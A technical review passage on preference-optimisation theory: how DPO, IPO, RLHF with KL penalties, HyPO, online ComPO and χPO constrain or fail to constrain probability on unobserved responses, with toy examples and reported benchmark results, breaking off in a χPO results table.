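A construction in Song and colleagues' appendix avoids the zero and carries over better. It uses a response so rare under the reference model that an error in its reward barely changes an average over reference samples. Suppose β = 0.1, all responses are equally good, and the reference model gives one of them once in 160,000 samples. If that response's implicit reward is too high by 2, the mean squared error is only 0.000025. The policy still gives the response more than 99.9% of its probability, because exp(2/0.1) is about 485 million. A dataset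 of ordinary size, with pairs drawn from the reference model, would probably not contain the response.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, kept unanimous labels but dropped the zero reference probabilities. They assumed that each response appears in only one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Under these conditions, a policy minimises the DPO loss exactly when it gives zero probability to every rejected response and nonzero probability to every preferred one. Such a policy can give nearly all its probability to responses outside the data. They remark that β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change which policies minimise the loss.

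Fixed labels are a more realistic assumption than they may appear, since most datasets have one label per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs. But having many parameters is different from having a separate parameter for each response, and the difference matters a great deal for which minimiser training reaches.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

Unanimous labels also weaken the reference constraint within the compared pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this to the infinite difference in reward that is required for the Bradley-Terry model to match such labels. The formula for π* divides this difference by β, the strength of the penalty, but the result is infinite for any β. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing response zero probability.

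This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response and the dataset has three labels for the pair, all three labels agree 52% of the time. If the dataset has only one label per pair, the observed preference is always unanimous.

In principle, RLHF has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps its scores finite, so β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO trains no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection. Developers can stop DPO training early, but then the limit depends partly on the stopping time, when β was meant to set it.

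"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also objects to the use of log-odds to measure preference in RLHF and DPO. On that scale, a rise from a 50% to a 73% chance of winning counts the same as a rise from 98% to 99.3%. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the model that produced the data, minus β times the reverse KL. Because this probability replaces the reward and lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't change the reference policy's odds between any two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

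To train on stored pairs, they derived a squared loss,

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

With a single fixed label, the IPO loss reaches zero when h equals 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Beyond that point the loss rises, which pushes the two responses back together. When a share p of the labels favours one response, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2β). For p = 0.88 and β = 0.1 that is 3.8 nats, compared with 20 nats for DPO. Under IPO, β therefore again limits how far apart the two responses in the pair move.

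The IPO loss does not constrain responses outside the pair, because h depends only on the two that people compared. Suppose the four-response example has one fixed label, A over B, and β = 1. The policy (0.0622, 0.0378, 0, 0.90) has an IPO loss of almost exactly zero. Yet it multiplies the reference policy's odds of D against A by more than 400, while the optimum of IPO's original objective could multiply them by at most 2.7. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both DPO and IPO, and adds that real data almost always contain too few constraints to single out one policy.

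Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique minimum, but the proof assumes that the model producing the data can give exactly the responses the reference model can give, and that the loss averages over all pairs of these responses. A finite dataset of texts contains only a tiny fraction of those pairs.

Proposition 4.2 by Song and colleagues shows what happens without that assumption. The reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and never gives the third. IPO's exact minimum fixes the odds between the two and lets any amount of probability go to the third, so the reverse KL can be infinite. (Their proof puts the best h at p/β, when it should be (2p − 1)/(2β), but the argument works with either.)

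### Which of the equal-loss policies training reaches

The DPO loss is known to have bad minimisers. They matter in practice only if training reaches them, and DPO training starts from the reference model, which is far from most of them.

The simplest case gives every response y its own adjustable number s(y), called a logit, with π(y) = exp(s(y))/Σ exp(s). The sum in the denominator cancels within a pair, so

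log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) = s(preferred) − s(rejected).

The only logits in the loss are those of the preferred and rejected responses, so the gradient with respect to every other logit is zero. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η and gradient weight w adds ηβw to the preferred response's logit, subtracts the same amount from the rejected response's logit, and leaves the logits of all unobserved responses at their reference-model values.

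Write δ(y) for the total change in a response's logit since the start. The policy at any moment is then

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(δ(y)) / Σ π_ref·exp(δ), with δ = 0 for every unobserved response.

This is the formula for π*, with β·δ(y) as the reward. So at every step, the policy is the RLHF optimum for a reward that is zero for all unobserved responses. We would get the same sequence of policies if we trained a table of rewards, starting from zero, on the same pairs with a learning rate β² times as large, and solved the KL-penalised problem exactly after each update. In the four-response example, the logit of A rises by 1 and that of B falls by 1, and DPO ends with probabilities of 0.615, 0.083, 0.294 and 0.0075, which is exactly the RLHF optimum.

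Gradient descent changes the logits only by combinations of the rows of Hejna's matrix X, so their component in its null space keeps its initial value. If each response has its own logit and training starts at the reference model, gradient descent therefore reaches none of the extreme policies above, even though they minimise the loss. In Xu's three-response example, the third response's probability starts at zero and stays there, so DPO approaches (1, 0, 0), the same answer as RLHF. In Fisch's setting, which explicitly assumes one parameter per response, the preferred responses' logits grow without limit while the unobserved responses' logits do not change, so the preferred responses eventually take all the probability.

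However, a response's probability can change even when its logit is fixed. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.01 to the preferred response, 0.50 to the rejected response and 0.49 to a single unobserved response, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively and β = 1.

| | Reference probability | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
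| Rejected | 0.50 | 0.184 | 0.262 |
| Unobserved | 0.49 | 0.490 | 0.699 |

The unobserved response's probability rises from 0.49 to about 0.70 at the exact RLHF optimum, because the rejected response loses much of its probability and the preferred one was too rare to take up much of it. A rise in unobserved probability during DPO training therefore does not by itself show that DPO has departed from the RLHF solution. The size of the rise also depends on how the unobserved response's reward of 0 compares with the other two rewards, which the preference comparison does not determine.

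When the reference model is uniform and each response has its own logit, unobserved responses can only lose probability, because equal and opposite changes to the logits always increase the sum of their exponentials. One of Song and colleagues' experiments is therefore puzzling, since the average probability of the responses left out of the comparisons rose. They set up 500 responses with rewards between −10 and 10, drew 10,000 pairs from half of them, and trained DPO with no features shared between responses.

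They do not say how the policy turned its parameters into probabilities or which reference model they used. The formula they print for a companion experiment may explain the rise, because it divides raw scores by their sum without first taking exponentials. That may be a misprint, but code that did the same would produce the rise. Under that rule, a small gradient step changes each score in inverse proportion to its size, so a rejected response loses more score than a preferred one gains. In the four-response example, DPO would end with probabilities of about 0.479, 0.065, 0.445 and 0.011 for A, B, C and D. The loss is the same as at the RLHF optimum, but C and D gain probability, whereas at that optimum they lose it. So even without shared parameters, the way a policy is parameterised affects which of the equal-loss policies training reaches.

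### When responses share parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each response. A training step that makes one response more likely changes weights that also produce every other response, including those that nobody compared.

Fisch and colleagues analysed a simple policy of this kind, a *bag-of-words* model, which has one parameter per word and scores a text by summing its words' parameters. They proved that DPO training on a single pair lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability at every step, provided the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word. Probability moves towards texts that repeat the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

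In a toy example, the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "thanks", every response has two words, and the reference model gives all nine responses equal probability. People prefer "yes thanks" to "no thanks". The table shows the policy after training has raised the log-odds of the first over the second by 6 nats.

| Response | Reference model | One parameter per response | One parameter per word |
|---|---|---|---|
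| "yes thanks" (preferred) | 0.111 | 0.740 | 0.045 |
| "no thanks" (rejected) | 0.111 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| "yes yes" (unobserved) | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.903 |
| The other six together | 0.667 | 0.221 | 0.052 |

The last two columns have the same DPO loss. With one parameter per word, "thanks" cancels because it appears in both responses, so the training signal only raises "yes" and lowers "no". The response "yes yes" contains the rewarded word twice. The preferred response gains probability at first, but "yes yes" is ahead of it from the first step and has reached about 0.38 when the preferred response peaks at about 0.165. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 6 nats is an implicit reward gap of only 0.6, where the gradient weight is still 0.35, so training would continue in the same direction.

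Real language models take account of word order and context, so this example illustrates a mechanism and does not predict how they will behave. But the result does not depend on an unusual reference model or an unlucky optimisation run. Gradient descent on the DPO loss, starting from the reference model, ends with 90% of the probability on a response that nobody judged.

Sharing can also help, and Song and colleagues use it to explain how DPO could improve a model while the probabilities of both responses in each pair fall. In their example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the policy's logits have the same form. The reference model is uniform and people compare only the first two responses. The printed proof gives the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the third response the worst and contradict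 the claim. With the weights swapped, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the example works. DPO learns from the comparisons that the second response is 4.5 better than the first. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third, so the policy also treats the third as 4.5 better than the second. At β = 1, it gives about 99% of the probability to the third response, which is the best but was never judged, and both compared responses become less likely.

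They also simulated a larger case, with 100 responses described by 16 features. The 10,000 preference pairs came from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response and, on average, lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data.

In this example, the shared features remove the freedom that the null-space argument describes, because a comparison between two responses determines the score of the third. That score can still be wrong. If the third response were harmful, the comparisons between the first two would be the same, and training would produce the same policy, with 99% of its probability on a harmful response. The example turns out well because the true reward depends on the features in the same way as the policy's scores do. A reward model built on the same features would extrapolate in the same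 way, so the same error could affect RLHF, to an extent that depends on β.

Xu and colleagues tested this in their toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy and the reward model were both small neural networks, and each prompt had one best response. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also mistakenly gave some uncovered responses high scores. PPO trained on those scores with an explicit KL penalty, but it still kept these responses rare and found the best policy.

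A probability of 0.11 is close to one in eight, so the reference model was probably near uniform. If it was, separate logits trained by plain gradient descent could not have doubled the probability of an uncovered response, and the most likely cause is the weights that the network shares across prompts and responses. The test therefore supports the view that DPO can push probability towards responses without any evidence in their favour. It supports the extreme cases less strongly, because the problem is tiny and artificial, and a rise to 0.23 is much smaller than the shift in a policy that has moved almost entirely outside its data.

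## The view that divergence must be penalised on the model's own samples

In Xu and colleagues' toy problem, PPO kept overrated responses rare and DPO did not. PPO samples new responses from the policy throughout training and penalises those that the policy produces more often than the reference model does. Song and colleagues argue that this sampling keeps RLHF near the reference model, and that methods trained only on stored pairs lack it.

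Because reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, any response that the policy starts to produce enters it, whether or not anyone has compared it. In the four-response example, the policy that answers D 90% of the time has a DPO gradient of zero. But nine in ten of its samples are D, and each has a log-ratio, log(π(D)/π_ref(D)), of log(0.90/0.01), or 4.5 nats. If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the reverse KL with respect to D's logit is

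π(D)·[log(π(D)/π_ref(D)) − KL] = 0.90 × (4.5 − 3.9) ≈ 0.54.

A step that reduces the KL therefore makes D less likely.

The strength of this correction depends on how often the policy produces the response. If training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in a million, the KL rises by less than 0.00001 nats, and a run that draws 100,000 responses will probably not sample it. The penalty can stop an unobserved response from becoming common, but it has almost no effect on one that stays rare, even if that response becomes a thousand times more likely.

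### The penalty token by token

PPO-style RLHF gives each token a penalty of β times its log-ratio and adds the reward model's score at the last token. In the simplest version, training then adjusts each token's probability according to the total reward from that token to the end, including the penalties on later tokens.

The later penalties matter because an early token can lead to text that the reference model would rarely write. Suppose the first word of a response has a log-ratio of 0.1 nats and the rest of the response adds 5 nats. The program penalises the first word for all 5.1 nats, so the policy learns to avoid openings that lead it far from the reference model. If the program penalised each token only for its own log-ratio, it would penalise the first word for just 0.1 nats.

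### KL estimates with the wrong gradient

Many newer programs put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, made this common. These programs estimate the KL from sampled responses and compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the KL estimate is correct on average.

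The reason is that the KL depends on the policy in two ways: through the log-ratio of each response and through which responses the policy samples. If k(y) is an estimate from one response whose average is the KL, the full gradient is

∇KL = average of ∇k(y) + average of k(y)·∇log π(y).

Automatic differentiation cannot pass gradients through the sampling step, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first term. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second. The table shows the result for three common estimates, where ℓ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and the whole response is treated as one choice.

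| Estimate | Average value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1: ℓ | Reverse KL | Zero | Reverse KL |
| K2: ℓ²/2 | Not the KL | Reverse KL | Neither KL |
| K3: ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average because its gradient is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. K3 adds a correction to K1 that reduces the estimate's variance. When K3 is in the loss, its average gradient comes entirely from that correction and happens to equal the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos therefore call its regularising effect incidental. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same account of the three estimates in the loss.

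Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

- **K1 in the reward**, the PPO-style penalty, trained stably.
- **K1 in the loss** was unstable in several runs. When it was stable, it performed much like training without a penalty, as the zero gradient predicts.
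- **K3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The last column of the table suggests why, since following that gradient reduces the reverse KL but increases the forward KL.
- **K3 in the loss**, the GRPO version, was stable but scored lower than K1 in the reward.

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics, and 19% higher on college science questions, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The science questions are unfamiliar prompts, so the science scores don't measure what happened to unobserved responses on the training prompts. The reward was an exact check of the final answer, so there were no reward-model errors for the penalty to guard against.

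The wrong gradient matters more when the model is far from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small KL, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each level of KL. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Versions that also penalised each token for later divergence reduced the KL faster still.

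K3 in the loss can also be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, reports severe instability and gradient spikes with K3 and recommends K2. K3 contains the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), which can be enormous for a whole response, whereas K2 has no such exponential term. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes another remedy, an unbiased gradient estimate that averages over possible next tokens instead of relying only on the one sampled.

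### Global and local coverage

A correctly computed penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model on average. To show why this should improve the result, Song and colleagues compared two conditions. Global coverage requires that no policy give any response more than C times its reference probability. If the policy can take any form, C is one divided by the smallest reference probability, so C is 100 in the four-response example. For a 75-token text with an average log-probability of −2 per token, C is at least e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. *Local KL-ball coverage* is weaker because it requires such a limit only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference model.

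Their positive theorems assume that the learned reward has a small mean squared error, ε, over responses drawn from the reference model. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward. The proofs have three steps:

1. The trained policy is optimal for the learned reward. It can therefore fall short of the true optimum only if the learned reward overrates its responses more than it overrates the optimal policy's responses.
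2. The assumption limits errors only on average over reference responses. If a policy gives a response C times as often as the reference model does, the error on that response counts C times as much.
3. The shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty is therefore at most proportional to C·√ε.

For DPO, C is the global limit. For RLHF, it is the local limit for policies with a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β, where every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′.

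The bound of 2R′/β follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum, which gives log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. The first term is at most R′/β. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, so log Z is at least −R′/β. Every log-ratio is therefore at most 2R′/β, and so is the reverse KL, which is an average of them.

This derivation proves more than Song and colleagues' lemma, which bounds only the average. They acknowledge that a policy with a small reverse KL can still make some responses vastly more likely, so they assume local coverage separately. But the exact RLHF optimum can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(2R′/β). With R′ = 1, this limit is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the theorem still separates RLHF from DPO in principle but guarantees very little about a real model.

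DPO has no such limit. Its guarantee requires global coverage, as Song and colleagues' counterexamples show. It also requires an accurate implicit reward, which the rigid policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example cannot achieve.

### Where the bounded reward does the work

RLHF fails in the same way as DPO if its reward model can output any number. Song and colleagues concede that if the score of the third response in their counterexample grows without limit, RLHF will give that response all the probability. They consider this unrealistic because developers normally clip or normalise reward scores before training the policy on them. They see no natural way to do the same to DPO's implicit reward.

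The advantage they prove for RLHF therefore depends on both the penalty and a limit on the reward scores. Penalising divergence on the policy's own samples ties its probabilities to the learned reward through the formula for π*, and limiting the scores restricts how far the reward can move those probabilities from the reference model's. Without that limit, the penalty can't guarantee that the policy stays within any particular distance of the reference model.

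### HyPO

If RLHF's advantage comes from a limited reverse KL, developers could impose that limit on DPO directly. Song and colleagues prove that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it considered only policies with a reverse KL below 2R′/β. Nobody can check every policy in advance, so they add the KL to the DPO objective with a weight λ. They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step works as follows:

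1. Draw a batch of stored preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss on them.
3. Draw some prompts and sample responses from the current policy. These responses need no labels and no reward model.
4. For each sampled response, compute log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), treat it as a fixed number, and multiply it by log π(y). The sum over the samples is the KL term.
5. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the KL term.

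Step 4 treats the log-ratio as fixed, so the gradient is log(π(y)/π_ref(y))·∇log π(y). Tang and Munos show that this is a correct estimate of the reverse-KL gradient, so HyPO avoids the errors described above.

The added term also determines the probabilities that DPO does not. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time in the four-response example. As λ approaches zero, HyPO's optimum approaches the policy with the smallest reverse KL among those that minimise the DPO loss.

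| Response | Reference model | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | HyPO optimum, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.615 | 0.457 |
| B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| C (acceptable, unobserved) | 0.39 | 0.294 | 0.469 |
| D (harmful, unobserved) | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.012 |

HyPO doesn't reproduce the RLHF optimum, but it rules out the policy that answers D 90% of the time. It also keeps the odds of C to D at 39 to 1, as in the reference model.

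Song and colleagues first tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, for one pass through the preference data, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
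| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The fall in KL is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. When the larger model was trained for five passes, HyPO also kept it closer to the reference model than DPO did.

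Such a small λ had a surprisingly large effect. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO's KL was about 20 nats lower than DPO's, which reduces HyPO's objective by only 0.002. If both methods had fully minimised their objectives, HyPO's DPO loss could have been at most 0.002 higher than DPO's. Real training stops earlier, but the result suggests that much of DPO's movement away from the reference model did almost nothing to fit the preferences, as we would expect if many policies have nearly the same DPO loss.

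The experiment is weaker evidence that sampling caused the gain in win rate. A larger β or a shorter run would also reduce DPO's KL, and Song and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal KL.

They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In MT-Bench, a language model gives each answer in a two-turn conversation a score out of 10.

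| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Average of five academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.10 | 26.0% | 25.3% | 65.07 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4% | 30.9% | 65.34 |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7% | 32.2% | 65.51 |

HyPO beat DPO on every measure in this test, although on MT-Bench it only matched the original model. But HyPO also had a length penalty, which added 0.02 per token to the log-ratio, or 10 nats for a 500-token response. DPO had no length penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the KL term.

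Sampling also made training slower. One pass through the chat data on eight A100 GPUs took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO. For summarisation, on four smaller GPUs, DPO took 1 to 2 hours and HyPO took 4 to 5 hours. HyPO still avoids the separate reward and value networks that PPO uses, but its win rate on summarisation was lower than PPO's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

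### When the reward model is wrong about an unobserved response

One objection is that RLHF's reward model also extrapolates to responses that nobody compared, so training on fresh samples can lead the policy to a harmful response that the reward model scores too highly.

In the four-response example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives D a score of 3 instead of 0. At β = 1, D's reference probability of 1% is multiplied by e³, or about 20. After rescaling, D's probability is about 13%. At β = 0.5, the factor is e⁶, or about 403, and D's probability rises to about 60%. The table also covers clipping all scores to between −1 and 1, and replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL.

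| Score given to D, and penalty | Probability of D, β = 1 | Probability of D, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, reverse KL | 0.75% | 0.38% |
| 3, reverse KL | 13% | 60% |
| 3 but clipped to 1, reverse KL | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 3, forward KL | 65% | 82% |

The last row uses Tang and Munos's formula for the optimum under a forward-KL penalty, β·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where c makes the probabilities sum to one. The forward KL increases only slowly as a rare response becomes common, so it gives much less protection against a rare response that the reward overrates. GRPO's K3 term applies the forward KL token by token, so these figures don't carry over to it exactly, but they do show that the choice of KL estimate can matter a great deal for unobserved responses.

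The objection is therefore right that sampling doesn't correct the reward. The KL term measures how much more common D has become, not whether D is harmful. HyPO has the same limitation, even though it has no reward model. If D resembles preferred responses, shared parameters can make it more likely while the DPO loss is falling, and the KL term only penalises that rise. A fixed β also can't guarantee safety, because the protection needed depends on the size of the reward error. But RLHF and DPO aren't equally exposed, because RLHF developers can clip the scores and raise β to limit how common D can become, while DPO's loss on stored pairs has no term that directly limits D.

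### Online ComPO

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO), a method without a differentiable preference loss. ComPO uses pairs where the reference model gives the two responses similar probabilities. It makes many small random changes to the model's output-layer weights, checks whether each change made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and combines the results into an update.

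The online version adds unlabelled samples from the current policy, as HyPO does. In its theoretical form, it rejects any update that would take the reverse KL above a limit τ. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy it accepts stays within the limit. They also prove that its shortfall from the best policy within that limit is at most C·√(reward error), where C is the local coverage constant. They assume local coverage separately because a limit on KL doesn't imply it.

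The practical form of online ComPO drops the hard limit, because computing the reverse KL exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. Instead, it averages the log-ratio per token over some samples and takes smaller steps when this average exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover this version. The samples affect only the size of each step, not its direction, so a policy that has drifted only takes a shorter next step, whereas HyPO's KL term pushes it back towards the reference model.

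They started from models already trained with DPO and compared ComPO with and without this adjustment.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected: offline → online | Arena-Hard: offline → online |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.20% → 17.43% | 30.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.35% → 12.70% | 11.9% → 12.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 40.00% → 42.07% | 57.7% → 63.3% |

Arena-Hard is another benchmark judged by a language model. All six scores improved, but they are single estimates. In repeated runs of offline ComPO on a different model, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval score was about 0.9 percentage points, so the gain for Llama could easily be due to chance. The scores also measure answer quality, so they don't show how much the adjustment limited the policy's movement.

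### The penalty in current training code

Open-source training code still includes KL terms. Tang and Munos point to TRL and Open Instruct, two open projects for fine-tuning language models, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. A KL term in the code doesn't show that developers gave it a meaningful weight for any particular model, or that its gradient was correct. A standard DPO stage has no penalty on the model's own samples.

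Evidence from reasoning tasks is also a poor guide to whether preference training needs the penalty. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave better results on mathematics, where a program checks each answer. They also found that a KL penalty could stabilise training when the samples came from an out-of-date copy of the policy. A learned reward model can score unfamiliar answers too highly, but an exact checker doesn't, so a small β is less risky in mathematics than with preference data.

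## The view that a KL penalty is too weak a safeguard

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million samples, and training raises its probability to 10% while shrinking everything else in proportion. The reverse KL is then

0.1·log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9·log(0.9) ≈ 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06 nats.

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change lowers the RLHF objective by only about 0.11. The gain in expected reward offsets this if the learned reward of the response is about 1.1 higher than the average of the others.

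The *chi-squared divergence* gives a very different figure for the same change:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = [the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over y drawn from π] − 1.

The rare response is now 100,000 times as likely as before and makes up a tenth of the samples, so chi-squared is about 10,000. If its reference probability were one in a billion, the KL would rise only to about 1.75 nats, while chi-squared would rise to about 10 million.

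Several groups have concluded that reverse KL is too weak a safeguard, even when correctly estimated on the policy's own samples. Some want a different divergence, and others a different reference model.

### Rare responses and unreliable rewards

The KL penalty takes the logarithm of each probability ratio before averaging, so a 100,000-fold increase in a response's probability counts as only 11.5 nats. This can do harm because reward models are less reliable on rare responses, which preference data usually lack.

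Suppose the reward model's mean squared error over reference responses is 0.0001, so that a typical error is 0.01. As in Song and colleagues' construction, an error on a very rare response barely affects this mean. The score of the one-in-a-million response could be wrong by 10, and a policy that gives it 10% of the time would overestimate its own average reward by 1. In general, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

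average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error under π_ref),

where C(π) is the average ratio in the formula above, or chi-squared plus one. In the example, √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, so the error is as large as the inequality allows. No limit on the KL gives a similar bound. However small the limit, a policy can stay within it and still have an enormous C(π) by favouring a rare enough response.

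In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use this relation to argue for a chi-squared penalty when developers cannot collect new preference labels during training. They see the penalty as a form of *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning of lowering scores where data are thin. If the data put one response's reward between 0.7 and 0.8 and another's between 0.2 and 1.4, a pessimistic method compares the lower bounds and picks the first response, although the second has the higher midpoint. A chi-squared penalty has a similar effect because it grows with the possible error in the policy's estimated reward.

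Pessimism can guarantee that a method does nearly as well as a target policy if the data cover that policy, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. Methods without pessimism generally need data that cover every policy they might choose, as with global coverage. One well-covered target is the policy that draws 16 responses from the reference model and keeps the best. It cannot make any response more than 16 times as likely as the reference model does, so its C(π) is at most 16.

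### An example where no β works well

Huang and colleagues prove that KL regularisation does not give this guarantee. Their example has two prompts and four responses, and the reference probabilities depend on the number of comparisons, n. The table shows one of the prompts with n = 1,000. Two of the responses are so rare that they may both be missing from the data. If both are missing, the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the rare responses fit the comparisons equally well. The last two columns show the optimal policies for the mistaken rewards at β = 0.072.

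| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 98.9% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.7% |

The KL-penalised policy earns half the true reward of a policy that always gives the safe response, even though the safe policy has a C(π) of only 2. Halving β raises the probability of the rare bad response to 99.9% with the KL penalty, but to only 0.7% with the combined penalty. Training on the policy's own samples would not help, because the policy in the KL column is already the exact RLHF optimum for the mistaken rewards.

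A larger β fixes the problem on this prompt but creates one on the other prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the rest and a strong penalty stops the policy from choosing it often enough. Huang and colleagues show that DPO's shortfall therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while the shortfall of their own method shrinks as 1/√n. The same proof covers DPO with an added supervised loss.

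The result is a worst case for datasets that contain neither rare response (at least 6% of datasets, by the paper's bound), and it assumes the learner breaks the tie between the two reward functions the wrong way. The loss can also be small. With n = 1,000 and the larger β, the proof guarantees a loss of only about 0.006 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), makes a small change to DPO. Write z for π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO's substitution for the reward is r(y) = β·log z plus a constant, which holds under a KL penalty. If the penalty is β times the sum of the KL and half the chi-squared divergence, the relation becomes

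r(y) = β·(z + log z) + a constant.

χPO therefore replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, its new *link function*. It also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The KL has to stay in the penalty because chi-squared alone can push an optimal probability to exactly zero, where the substitution fails.

The extra z matters most for responses that have become much more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal χPO policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty.

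The main theorem says that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any target policy π* by at most a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(C(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies the network can express, and V limits how far apart the implicit rewards of any two responses can be. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs drawn from the reference model, and a network that can express the optimal policy. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when R = 1 but about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β depends on C(π*), and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

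Much of the theorem's protection comes from the limit V. In the earlier four-response example at β = 1, the policy (0.085, 0.015, 0, 0.90) minimises the χPO loss, just as a similar policy minimised the DPO loss, yet it gives the harmful response 90% of the time. The theorem's assumption excludes this policy because its implicit reward for the harmful response is about 95 higher than for the preferred one. If V were 4, no permitted policy could give the harmful response a probability above 4%. With DPO's logarithm and the same limit, the probability could reach about 36%. But χPO clips only the implicit rewards of compared pairs, so training doesn't enforce the limit on responses that nobody compared.

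Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
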